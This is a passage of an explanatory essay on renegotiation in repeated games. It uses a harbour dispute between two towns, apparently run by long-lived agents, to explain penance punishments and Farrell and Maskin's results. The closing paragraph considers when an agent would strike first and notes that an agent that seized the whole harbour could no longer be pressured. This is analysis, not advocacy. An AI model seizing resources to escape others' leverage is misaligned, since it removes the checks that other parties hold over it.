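The towns could also remember every offence but agree on a punishment that ends. A threat to stop cooperating for ever is less believable because both towns would gain by dropping it. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines how much cooperation can survive if the parties can always renegotiate in this way.

Farrell had conjectured that no cooperative agreement in the prisoner's dilemma could survive renegotiation. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* showed that he was wrong, because patient players can use punishments that benefit the victim. In the harbour example, which uses Farrell and Maskin's payoffs, the northern town cheats and then keeps the agreement for a year while the southern town breaks it. The north loses 1 that year and the south earns 3. Then both return to cooperation.

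The south has no reason to skip this penance, since the south earns more than the usual 2 during it. With a discount factor of 0.95, permanent cooperation is worth 40 to the north, and cheating followed by a year of penance is worth about 38. If the north refuses to do its penance, the punishment starts again the next year, which leaves it worse off than accepting would. The arrangement deters cheating whenever the discount factor is at least a third, which is also the threshold for a threat to end cooperation forever.

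A penance could therefore partly replace death and forgetting. After an accidental breach, the towns have one bad year and then cooperate again, even though the same agents remain in charge and remember everything. A shared record would help, because the south profits from each penance and so has a reason to accuse the north falsely. The north would also need to accept fault, which it might not do after a collision in fog.

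Not every conflict allows such a punishment. Farrell and Maskin give the example of a modified game of stone, scissors, paper in which no cooperation survives renegotiation. They also consider two firms that agree to keep prices high. For the deal to survive renegotiation, each firm must receive almost a third of the joint profit if they compete by setting prices, or at least a ninth if they compete by choosing how much to produce. Under a more unequal deal, the favoured firm would have to give up some profit to punish the other, so it would rather renegotiate. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs by making the conditions for a workable agreement slightly stricter, but these minimum shares don't depend on the faulty step.

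This result partly answers the fear that long-lived agents would be stuck with bad settlements. If they can renegotiate freely, the most unequal settlements may be the hardest to maintain. But memory can make renegotiation harder. In *Reneging and Renegotiation*, players distrust the promises of a player who has cheated, including a promise to behave if they overlook the offence. This distrust makes much more cooperation possible in some games, because a cheat can't easily talk its way out of punishment, but it rules out some efficient outcomes in others.

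A town would have little reason to strike first to avoid a system of penances, since the victim gains from each penance and the offender prefers it to a longer quarrel. But the offender accepts a penance only because it still needs the other town's cooperation. If the northern agent had seized the whole harbour and could hold it alone, the southern town could not pressure it by withholding cooperation.
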